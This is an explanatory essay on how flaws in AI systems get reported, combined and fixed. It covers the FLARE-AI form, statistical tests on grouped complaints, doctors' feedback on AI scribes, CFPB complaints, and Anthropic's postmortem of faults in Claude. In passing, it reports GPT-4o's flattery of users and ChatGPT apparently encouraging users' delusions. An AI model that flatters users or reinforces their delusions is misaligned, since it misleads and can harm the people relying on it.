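The amount of information requested also varies, from 7 fields in OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 in MITRE ATLAS's. Recipients want enough detail to reproduce a flaw, but researchers warned that long forms discourage people from reporting. Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because that makes it more urgent, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

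The fourth problem is that reports tend to stay with the developer that receives them. An attack that works on one model often works on others, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who found the flaw has to tell each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre told Stanford HAI that researchers tend either to email the developer privately or to shame it on social media, and neither guarantees a fix.

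Finally, most systems give no guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, mainly child sexual abuse material, which image and video generators can produce.

### One report through FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website, to deal with all five problems. Anyone can use it to report a flaw or an incident in any general-purpose AI system. For example, a researcher who reproduces the error that confused Ashley MacIsaac with another man could report it there.

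The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, whether real or synthetic?

The researcher would answer yes to the first question, because of the cancelled concert, and probably no to the other two. The first two answers determine whether the report counts as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. MacIsaac's case would be a real-world incident, so the researcher would not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

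The researcher then names the affected system and can add contact details. FLARE-AI displays policies for that system that the output may have violated. An earlier version labeled these "policy violations", but testers worried that this sounded like admitting they had broken the rules themselves, so the label is now "potential policy violations".

FLARE-AI next classifies the flaw's effects, using categories adapted from AIAAIC that include psychological, economic and reputational harm. It has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because academics pointed out that a behavior such as flattering users may do little harm to one person but a lot across a whole population. The MacIsaac error would rate high for the individual, but its rating for society would depend on how often the system confuses people who share a name, which the researcher may not know.

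Only six fields are required, so a report can be quick. People with more time can fill in up to 30, including steps for reproducing the output, supporting files and plans for publication. Reporters can choose "unknown" for some fields, since outsiders often cannot tell which version of a model they used.

FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that software can read. The simpler version, JSON, gives each answer a standard label, so a recipient can load the answers into a database without retyping them. A second version, JSON-LD, also records how items are related, such as which company developed the affected model. FLARE-AI can convert the file into formats that CERT/CC and other organisations already use.

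The researcher can download the file without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default. Alternatively, the researcher can send it to organisations on a list of developers, security agencies and databases, with the most relevant ones already selected. In this case, Google and the AI Incident Database would be obvious choices. If the chosen organisations accept the file, the researcher does not have to fill in the same details for each one.

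### Reports about child sexual abuse material

A tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children has found a serious flaw, but may commit a crime by keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer. Good intentions may be no defence, because some of these are strict-liability offences, for which prosecutors do not have to prove intent. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave people reporting flaws any guidance on this.

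If a reporter answers yes to the question about such material, FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission and shows which authorities to contact. Child-safety experts suggested the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation. They also warned that people might describe the same problem in different ways, so the guidance appears when someone chooses a related category, such as harm to children.

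Blocking the report protects the reporter and the recipients, but the developer then does not hear about the flaw through FLARE-AI. The experts had recommended a second, stripped-down report that would identify the model and the type of risk without any prompts or images. That would be a better solution if the form could reliably keep illegal details out.

### What happens after someone presses send

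FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues said at the time that it sent reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still connecting it to others. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used it since.

One channel already in use for reporting flaws is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts review each report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a public identifier for the flaw, as they do for ordinary software. This could help a lot with an attack that works on several companies' models. It is less clear what CERT/CC would do with a report of defamation or bias, since its expertise is in security.

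Recipients take part in FLARE-AI voluntarily, and a report sent through it does not oblige a developer to investigate, reply or fix anything. The site also does not prepare reports for regulators, who may have separate powers to demand information about serious incidents. FLARE-AI therefore makes it easier to notify a company but does not make the company accountable in Bovens's sense.

No one yet knows whether FLARE-AI will increase the number of useful reports. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing parts. But Longpre and colleagues leave measuring the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Their experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and the form's testers were professionals. An ordinary user who has just received dangerous advice may find even six required fields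 too many.

More reports could also overwhelm the people who review them. Specialists quoted in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* expect FLARE-AI to struggle with irrelevant submissions and to need support from bodies with the authority to confirm cases. In bug bounty programs, AI already lets people write security reports much faster than staff can check them. HackerOne, the platform behind Anthropic's form, received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. It started using AI agents to close spam and duplicates automatically, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026).

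HackerOne also began to require researchers to verify their identities before submitting anything. Anthropic's form was one of the three that allowed anonymity when Longpre and colleagues examined it in 2025, so fewer than three may allow it now. Identity verification discourages spam, but it may also deter employees who fear retaliation.

Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit. The Italian startup Bynario then found a serious flaw in macOS that could give attackers full control of a computer, but had reached the limit and could not report it. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* also reports that Apple has since contacted Bynario.

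Filtering out duplicate reports suits software bugs better than harmful outputs. One good report is usually enough to fix a security hole, so closing the duplicates saves time. But 50 similar complaints about a biased chatbot may be the best evidence that the problem is widespread, and a recipient who deletes 49 of them loses that evidence.

Governments have so far put more effort into security too. In July 2026 the US government announced Gold Eagle, a central clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI discovers. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* reports that security specialists want it to detect duplicates and require a minimum of evidence, so that it doesn't pass on thousands of unchecked alerts. FLARE-AI, by contrast, collects flaws in AI systems themselves. A bill in the US Congress would come closer to that purpose. El Destape reports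 that it would have NIST develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

### Legal protection for testers

To show that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, a tester usually has to ask for them, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could close the tester's account or take legal action. A safe harbour reduces this risk by protecting people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. A company can offer one in its disclosure policy, and legislators can create one.

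The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues describe is partial. US copyright law restricts breaking technical locks on protected software, but the Copyright Office has made limited exceptions for security research. The OECD and the European Union have promoted immunity for researchers who act within an authorised disclosure scheme.

Requiring a scheme to be authorised could exclude many of the people in this section. If a company's policy covers only security holes, someone who tests its chatbot for racial bias may not qualify for its protection. Piao and colleagues found that policies exclude jailbreaks more often than almost anything else, although testers often need jailbreaks to show that a safety rule does not work. A tester's protection therefore depends on the country and the wording of each company's policy, and a volunteer is unlikely to have a lawyer to check.

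In 2025 Longpre and other researchers made a broader proposal that AI companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. MIT News summarises the plan in three parts: standard flaw reports, support from large AI firms for outside researchers who disclose flaws, and a system for sharing flaws between providers. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and the beginnings of a sharing system, but it cannot give testers permission on a company's behalf. Longpre and colleagues still describe safe harbours as "essential" and acknowledge that a better form does not settle whether the person filling it in could be liable.

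## Combining individual reports into evidence about a system

A flaw report can prove that a system went wrong at least once. To find out how often it goes wrong, or whether it harms some people more than others, someone usually has to compare many reports about the same system. In June 2025 Dai and colleagues proposed a framework for doing this, called aggregated individual reporting, which they revised in June 2026. It has three parts:

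1. Individual reporting: people report specific experiences with one system.
2. Aggregation: an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
3. Action: the administrator responds when the combined reports point to a problem.

For example, a non-profit could collect complaints from people who applied to a bank for loans. If the complaints suggested that the bank's algorithm refused financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, the non-profit could gather evidence for a discrimination case.

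A single applicant could not show this, because someone whose application fails knows the result but not how the bank treated similar people. To that person, a fair refusal and a discriminatory one may look the same. Volunteers in the user audits by DeVos and colleagues were similarly sometimes unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour was harmful, because they did not know what other people had experienced.

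Most existing channels lack at least one of the three parts. Bug bounties collect individual reports, but companies usually handle each bug separately. The AI Incident Database covers many systems, so counting its entries reveals little about any one of them. According to Dai and colleagues, no public channel with all three parts is in mainstream use for AI systems.

Dai and colleagues also make a political argument for building one. They think people who live with an AI system should be able to object to what it does, just as people in a democracy can object to what a government does once it is in power. Most proposals for "democratic" AI instead let the public influence a system before its release.

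### Comparing one group's reports with everyone else's

Suppose an AI system has 10,000 users. One group of 2,000 users submits 60 reports of some harm, and the other 8,000 users submit 140. The group submits 3 reports per 100 users and the others submit 1.75, so the group's reporting rate is 1.71 times as high.

The group may suffer more harm, or its members may just be more likely to report it. Nobody can tell which from the reports alone, but an analyst can assume a limit on the difference in likelihood of reporting and calculate the group's minimum relative harm rate. If the group's members are up to 1.5 times as likely as others to report the same harm, their harm rate is at least 1.14 times that of the others (the ratio of report rates, 1.71, divided by 1.5). If they are up to twice as likely, the minimum is 0.86 times, so the group could suffer more harm than the others, the same amount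 or less.

These figures don't account for chance, so the last column of the table uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which is about 1.27 if each user files at most one report.

| How readily the group reports the same harm | Lowest harm ratio, ignoring chance | Lowest harm ratio, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| As readily as the others | 1.71 | 1.27 |
| Up to 1.5 times as readily | 1.14 | 0.85 |
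| Up to twice as readily | 0.86 | 0.64 |

With 200 reports, the evidence is therefore convincing only if the two groups report about equally readily. The analyst would need about five times as many users and reports, at the same rates, for the middle row to stay above 1 after allowing for chance.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of reasoning into a statistical test. They compare each group with the whole population, including the group itself. In the example, the group makes up 20% of users but files 30% of reports, so its share of reports is 1.5 times its share of users.

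The administrator first chooses a threshold, β. For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of reports is less than β times its share of the population. If the reports provide strong enough evidence against this hypothesis, the administrator flags the group.

To infer harm rates from reports, Dai and colleagues compare the number of reports per actual harm in a group with the same ratio in the whole population. They assume that the group's ratio is at most b times the population's. Under that assumption, a group flagged for exceeding the threshold β suffers harm at a rate at least β/b times the average. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25) and a group exceeds a threshold of 1.75, its harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

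The method's comparison between groups still works if only one harmed person in ten reports, as long as that rate is the same in every group. However, the administrator has to get b from another source, such as a survey or a check of the company's records, because the reports leave out harms that people kept to themselves.

### Testing while reports arrive

An administrator who checks the figures after every report will eventually see an alarming result by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which account for repeated checking. They also divide the permitted error among all the groups, because each additional group tested is another chance for a false alarm.

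One type of test counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. It has a quick version with an approximate error guarantee and a slower one with an exact guarantee. If the administrator tested only the group of 2,000 users above and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm, even the quick version would need at least 62 of the 200 reports to come from that group to conclude that it was over-represented at all. The group filed 60, so the test would not raise an alarm yet.

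The other type works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake and bets that each new report will come from the group. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake should not grow on average, so large winnings are evidence against it. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to 10%, the test requires the stake to grow 290-fold.

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, taken from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, assuming that no group filed false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

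When the reports were replayed in the order they arrived, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. The quick counting test would have flagged them on 22 February, after 34 reports. The betting test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, but 12- to 15-year-olds did not become eligible for a vaccine until about 10 May.

This is encouraging, because researchers originally confirmed the risk to young men through later analysis of more data. But Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021 someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, perhaps from doctors' published case studies.

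In a second, harder trial, Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed the racial disparities that journalists had found in US mortgage approvals in 2019. They took data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and defined the harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so they simulated them in three ways. In the first, applicants in better financial health were more likely to complain about a refusal. In the second, everyone who did not get a loan complained. In the third, applicants in worse financial health were more likely to complain, so many reports did not reflect the defined harm.

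With the threshold β at 1.2, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. In all three versions, the first group it flagged actually suffered the harm at about 1.7 times the average rate. With β at 1.8, the test needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

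The simulated applicants were also very willing to complain. Even the least willing had a 10% chance of reporting, so a real channel might take much longer to collect enough reports. When two groups are equally over-represented, the tests flag the larger one first, so small groups would wait longest, which is a drawback if the purpose is to protect minorities.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

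Real feedback is messier than a list of people who did or did not suffer one defined harm. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments from doctors at a large US hospital system who used Abridge, software that listens to appointments and drafts medical notes. Doctors chose whether to use it and could comment on each note in the app.

The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors left written comments on 467 of these appointments, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the doctors wrote any comments.

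Dai and colleagues used software to group comments with similar meanings and then read the groups themselves. They removed 77 comments that had little to do with safety, such as praise and sentence fragments. One group consisted of 22 comments about the software being evaluated correctly writing the "s" in "restless legs syndrome". Grouping the remaining 390 comments again separated the types of error more clearly.

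The largest group of comments, 72 in total, concerned medication errors such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Other doctors complained that the software invented conditions, left out surgical risks the doctors had discussed with patients, or confused a patient's statements with a carer's.

The 72 comments make up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback and are equivalent to 0.14% of the 50,123 appointments. Neither percentage is the rate of medication errors in the notes, because both count only reported errors and a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. To estimate the true rate, the hospital could have experts check a random sample of notes, including ones that nobody complained about.

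A few doctors also had a large influence on the results; one submitted 151 comments. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. The group's size does not show that the software was worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties. When Dai and colleagues kept at most 10 comments per doctor, a sleep group of 13 comments remained.

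Dai and colleagues also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. These doctors described similar errors, which makes it less likely that the comments reflected only a few unusual users of Abridge. But some doctors praised the software's accuracy and said it prevented mistakes they would have made while typing and listening at once. The researchers conclude that the safety problems are real but that they cannot say how common such problems are.

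Their study ends with the analysis, so it leaves out the action part of aggregated individual reporting. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a channel that went further, for another scribe called Hyperscribe. Clinicians submitted at least 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the project team linked each one to a record of an internal investigation.

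In one case, engineers changed the software's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. In others, the software worked as designed but the clinician had expected something different. One investigation concerned a mix-up of two patients' data, and the cause was unclear. A single confirmed report of such a mix-up is enough to justify an urgent search, which is the only way to find out how many patients were affected.

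### Vaccines, YouTube and taxi apps

Other fields have more experience of acting on combined reports. Patients can report to VAERS if they choose, while vaccine manufacturers and health professionals must. Officials look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. According to Dai and colleagues, this has revealed many clinically important side effects.

An unusual number of reports to VAERS gives officials a reason to collect more data, carry out research and warn people, and the results can lead them to change vaccination guidelines. The reports do not prove that a vaccine caused the problem, since some people would have become ill anyway. Unlike most AI channels, VAERS has an administrator with both the job of looking for patterns and the authority to respond to them.

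Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had no such authority when it studied YouTube in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to report videos they regretted watching. Mozilla combined the reports and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, some of which broke YouTube's own rules. People who did not speak English were worst affected.

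YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result, so Mozilla could not find out whether the reports had made any difference.

FairFare, a tool that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, appears to have achieved more. Dai and colleagues credit its statistics with helping drivers organise and influencing legislation. In both projects, people already suspected the problem, but the combined data made it harder for a company to dismiss their experiences as isolated cases.

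Social media can informally do some of the work of combining reports. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people shared the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, whereas Reddit threads about people whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to encourage remained a collection of individual stories. This is a conjecture, and the flattery was also easier for OpenAI to fix than the delusions, because it could restore the previous model.

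Outside projects often struggle to survive. Many depend on foundation grants, and some disappear when the money runs out. UberCheats, another browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

### Whether finance complaints led to enforcement

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, runs one of the largest public complaint systems. It forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues contrast the CFPB's system with VAERS because the CFPB's concentrates on resolving each complaint. They write that, as far as they know, insights from the complaint database have not led to further enforcement or legislation.

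The CFPB gives a different account in *The Bureau's Enforcement Work*, which lists consumer complaints among the sources the agency relies on to decide whether to open an investigation. *Four million complaints*, also by the CFPB, says that complaints show the agency where to focus supervision and enforcement. It adds that more than half of the published complaints concern credit reports and that the agency had begun writing new rules on credit reporting. But an agency has an interest in saying that it uses the complaints it collects, and neither statement traces a particular case to a pattern in the database.

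In October 2015 UniRush, the company behind the RushCard prepaid card, switched to a payment system run by Mastercard, and many customers could not get at their money. The CFPB received about 830 complaints from RushCard users. Before that, it had received an average of 213 complaints a month about all prepaid products combined, according to *CFPB Orders UniRush, Mastercard to Pay $13 Million over RushCard Outage* from FinTech Futures. The CFPB later ordered UniRush and Mastercard to pay $13 million.

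However, FinTech Futures also reports that the CFPB had asked for complaints on social media after the outage. The agency therefore already knew about the problem, and the complaints may have helped build the case without prompting it.

State officials, politicians and journalists can use the complaints too. *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* describes how complaints led ProPublica's reporters to a Wisconsin tribe's lending business, which charged around 600% annual interest. A few months after their story appeared, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. It denied the allegations but agreed to stop lending in the state and forgive residents' outstanding loans. ProPublica does not show that its story caused the settlement. Four senators did explicitly respond to another of its stories, on errors in credit reports, by writing to the credit bureaus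 to demand answers.

Depositors may also impose a cost on banks. *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) found that banks under CFPB supervision lost uninsured deposits after consumer complaints about them, and responded by offering higher interest rates. Uninsured deposits are sums above the government-guaranteed limit, so their owners have more reason to worry about a bank.

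Dai and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that complaints have played no part in enforcement. A narrower version of their claim may still be right, because none of this evidence shows the CFPB punishing a company for a violation it discovered by statistically analysing many complaints. Academics have found worrying trends in the database through this kind of analysis, so the complaints contain enough information for it.

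The CFPB has since become much less likely to act on such findings. *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a count by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, lists 47 cases that the agency dismissed or terminated under its new leadership, and one that it started. On 14 August 2026, the CFPB stopped publishing people's written accounts of their complaints, saying they were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative.

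Outsiders can still count complaints by category, but they now need a freedom of information request to read new ones. This makes it much harder to find a problem that fits no existing category. ProPublica points out that the CFPB has also removed the option to consent to publication, so a later administration could not publish the missing accounts.

### Missing reports, false reports and unknown totals

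Far fewer people complain than suffer harm, even when a regulator encourages them to come forward. The CFPB concluded that the RushCard failures harmed tens of thousands of consumers. Even if the figure was only 20,000, the 830 complaints came from about 4% of them.

Having few reports makes a problem harder to detect, but unequal reporting is worse because it can point to the wrong group. Dai and colleagues cite studies of existing systems which found that different groups often report different types of problem at different rates. If an AI system harms one group twice as often as another, but people in that group are half as likely to report the harm, the two groups will file equal numbers of reports per person and the harm will look evenly spread.

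A small number of false reports can also distort the results. In the example with 2,000 users, 25 false reports could create the whole gap between the groups. Without them, the group would have filed 35 reports, or 1.75 per 100 users, the same rate as everyone else. In their basic form, the tests by Dai, Gradu and colleagues also assume that reports are independent of one another, which isn't true when people file them as part of a coordinated campaign.

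Even honest mistakes make it difficult to estimate how many people suffered harm. Suppose a group of 2,000 people files 60 reports, and 2% of the unharmed members report by mistake. If 4% of the harmed members report, then about 1,000 people were harmed. If 40% report, then only about 53 were. An administrator who wants to estimate the number of people harmed therefore needs good evidence about how often both harmed and unharmed people report.

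A surge in complaints can be hard to interpret. In June 2026 the CFPB reported that complaints about credit reporting had grown from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. It blamed credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf, and concluded that it could not rely on the data to reflect the market. The Federal Trade Commission, which also collects consumer complaints, has not seen a similar surge, according to *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start* (2026), published by Mondaq. This suggests that much of the increase comes from how people use the CFPB's system.

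But complaints written with help from a company or an AI tool are not necessarily false. The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. These figures are uncertain because the CFPB found that companies defined this kind of relief differently. An administrator could learn more by checking a random sample of the complaints, one option that Dai and colleagues suggest for any reporting channel.

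The CFPB has instead started requiring people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a phone number. It also tells them to dispute errors with the credit bureaus before complaining to the CFPB. Like HackerOne's identity checks, these steps may put off people with genuine complaints as well as abusers.

A count of reports means little without the number of people who could have reported. A bank with ten million customers will probably receive more complaints than one with ten thousand, even if it treats its customers better. The CFPB had handled more than 1.9 million complaints when it said it was still exploring ways to show them alongside companies' size and market share.

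The US government publishes figures on how many people have been vaccinated, but even these lack some detail. The data that Dai, Gradu and colleagues used gave separate totals for age and sex, so they estimated the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the two shares. The estimate would be wrong if young men were unusually keen or reluctant to get vaccinated.

AI companies know how many people use their products, but outsiders usually do not. Outsiders have even more difficulty finding out how many people asked a chatbot about a particular topic, such as medication, or how many of those people belonged to a particular ethnic group. The company may not know the ethnic breakdown either, and many users would not want it to.

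### Reports compared with analysis of all chats

A company can avoid some of these problems by analysing conversations directly. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, which groups similar Claude conversations together. Claude then writes a label for each group. The aim is to discover uses of the chatbot that nobody at Anthropic thought to look for.

Clio does not depend on users deciding to complain, so a few enthusiastic reporters cannot dominate the results as they did in the scribe study. It also supplies a total, so if Anthropic finds 50 conversations with the same fault, it can compare that count with the number of similar conversations in the batch.

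But a conversation often does not show whether anything went wrong. A user who receives a plausible but false answer may thank the chatbot and leave. A doctor who reads an AI-written note knows what the patient said, and Ashley MacIsaac knew that he had no criminal convictions. That knowledge may not appear in the conversation, which is why Dai and colleagues consider reports a separate source of evidence. Reports can also describe what happened afterwards, such as a cancelled concert or a wrong prescription.

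The two methods would work well together because a company could use a handful of reports to decide which fault to search for, then search the conversations to see how often it occurs.

Only the company can do this, however, because it holds the conversations and has good privacy reasons for not sharing them. Outsiders must rely on what users publish. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An outsider could have noticed this growth almost as it happened. But the posts cannot show how many people used ChatGPT in this way, which OpenAI might be able to determine from its usage data, or whether the new model caused the change.

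## From user report to internal incident and fix

A company that spots a pattern in its complaints still has to find the cause and fix it. For serious faults, software companies usually open an incident, which means they put someone in charge, pull engineers off other work and keep a record of what they do. Outsiders rarely see this, but Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two cases, in 2025 and 2026, in which users complained for weeks before the company fixed the faults.

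### From complaint to reply

Suppose a chatbot starts quoting adult doses to parents who ask about children's medicine, and 40 people complain through thumbs-down forms, support emails and social media. Staff first have to gather the complaints into one queue, ideally with the conversation, time and model version attached to each.

Staff then look for duplicates. The AI risk playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a database of reported errors that includes the number of reports, their severity and the company's response. Staff would therefore link all 40 complaints to one entry and record how many there were.

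NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises staff to confirm that an incident has occurred, then estimate its severity and urgency, rather than handle incidents in order of arrival. A credible report that a chatbot gave a wrong dose should be handled before 500 complaints about its tone.

Someone then has to take responsibility for the problem. NIST suggests that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident, and its AI playbook includes a question about whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". If the person responsible lacks that authority, they can only ask another team to act.

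Engineers next try to reproduce the fault, because it is hard to confirm a fix for a fault they have never seen. This is difficult with generative models. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose in 5% of attempts, an engineer who asks the question 20 times still has a 36% chance of seeing only correct answers. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

The company should limit the harm even before it knows the cause, a step known as containment. It could stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses, or restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Investigators can then reconstruct what happened and look for the root cause. They also need to check whether the fault affects other medicines, languages or products. NIST warns that a superficial check can allow an incident to continue elsewhere without the organisation knowing.

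After engineers fix a fault, they can turn the reported conversations into tests that the old version should fail and the new version should pass. Running these tests before every later release makes it harder for the fault to return unnoticed.

Finally, the company replies to the people who complained, and for the most serious harms it may also have to notify an authority. In this example, it is more urgent to warn the parents who did not complain, since some may still be giving their children the wrong dose.

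### What NIST and ISO ask for

NIST's incident guide describes most of these steps, but only for cybersecurity. It defines an incident as something that threatens information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. A wrong dose given by a chatbot that is working normally would probably not qualify. The guide tells organisations to let outsiders report possible incidents, to monitor those reports carefully, and to take them seriously.

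NIST's AI playbook, which is voluntary, covers wrong outputs but in less detail. It suggests that companies respond to reported problems, document them, and compare what users say with internal measures of performance. It also suggests measuring how quickly staff respond to errors and asking incident handlers whether they have enough staff and resources.

NIST has been working on something more specific. In March 2026 it reported repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including guidance on incidents (NIST, 2026). Two months later, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in a set of NIST slides titled *AI Incident Management*.

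Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, users and other interested parties must be able to report adverse impacts, according to *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.8*, a summary by ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. But the standard avoids "specific guidance on management processes", according to its introduction, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces in full. A company could therefore follow the standard whether it takes a day or a month to investigate a report.

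Customers cannot easily tell which kind of company they are dealing with. Anthropic gives dates for the faults and repairs in its two postmortems (reports written after an incident), but it does not disclose how many user reports it received, how many people sort them or how long a report waits before someone reads it. HackerOne's AI agents already sort security reports, but it is unclear how well they would handle complaints about wrong answers.

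### Three faults in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It aims for the same quality everywhere, but a fault can affect only one group of servers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first fault to 5 August. The company was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in up to a million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes. It mistakenly sent some ordinary requests, about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests, to those servers, which answered them badly.

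Users began to complain in early August, but staff found it hard to distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

By then there were two more faults. One was a wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other appeared when engineers tried to fix a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. Anthropic had been using a workaround for that bug since December 2024. The engineers thought they had found the cause, so they removed the workaround, but it had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, which translates the model's code for Google's TPU chips.

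On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints had jumped on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one programmer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. This made the reports seem to contradict each other.

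Before release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups. These tests did not catch the problem because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test task. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

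Engineers removed the faulty setting on 2 September and deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September. They also undid the change behind the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. Later they noticed complaints about another model, Opus 3, that fitted the same bug, and undid the change there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution. This was sensible because waiting for proof could have delayed a fix for users indefinitely.

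Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, told users on 9 September that two of the faults had been resolved and thanked them for the "detailed community reports" that had helped to isolate the faults. But according to the postmortem, the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform only by 16 September. Some users' requests may therefore still have been misrouted after they read that the problem was over.

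### Why a small fault hardly moves the ratings

Thumbs-down ratings would not have made the first fault obvious. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of normal answers and 30% of faulty ones. These two figures are invented, but the shares of faulty answers below come from Anthropic. When 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate is:

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 30% = 5.2%

When 16% are faulty, it is:

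0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 30% = 9%

The table's last column gives the number of ratings needed for the rise to be twice the standard error, which measures how much the rate typically varies by chance.

| Share of faulty answers | Overall thumbs-down rate | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's cloud service) | 5.05% | About 940,000 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 at first) | 5.2% | About 47,500 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 9% | About 120 |

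A popular chatbot might collect 47,500 ratings quickly, so chance is a smaller obstacle than drift in the normal rate. An influx of new users or an unpopular redesign can change that rate even when there is no new fault. If the rate usually drifts between 4.7% and 5.3% from week to week, a rate of 5.2% will not look unusual however many ratings the company has.

Comparing servers would work much better. Of 50 ratings for ordinary requests that went to the wrong servers, about 15 would be thumbs-down, compared with two or three elsewhere. To compare them, the company has to record which server, model version and settings produced each answer. Anthropic wrote that it knew complaints online had increased but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Checking hundreds of groups of servers would also produce false alarms, for the same reason that testing many groups of people does.

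The example also assumes that users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. If they rate faulty answers three times as often as good ones, a 0.8% fault pushes the overall rate to about 5.6%. That would be easier to spot, but still much less dramatic than complaints from the people who kept getting bad answers.

### When engineers may read conversations

Anthropic's internal rules limit when engineers can read user conversations to investigate bad answers, particularly conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The company acknowledged that these rules protected privacy but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

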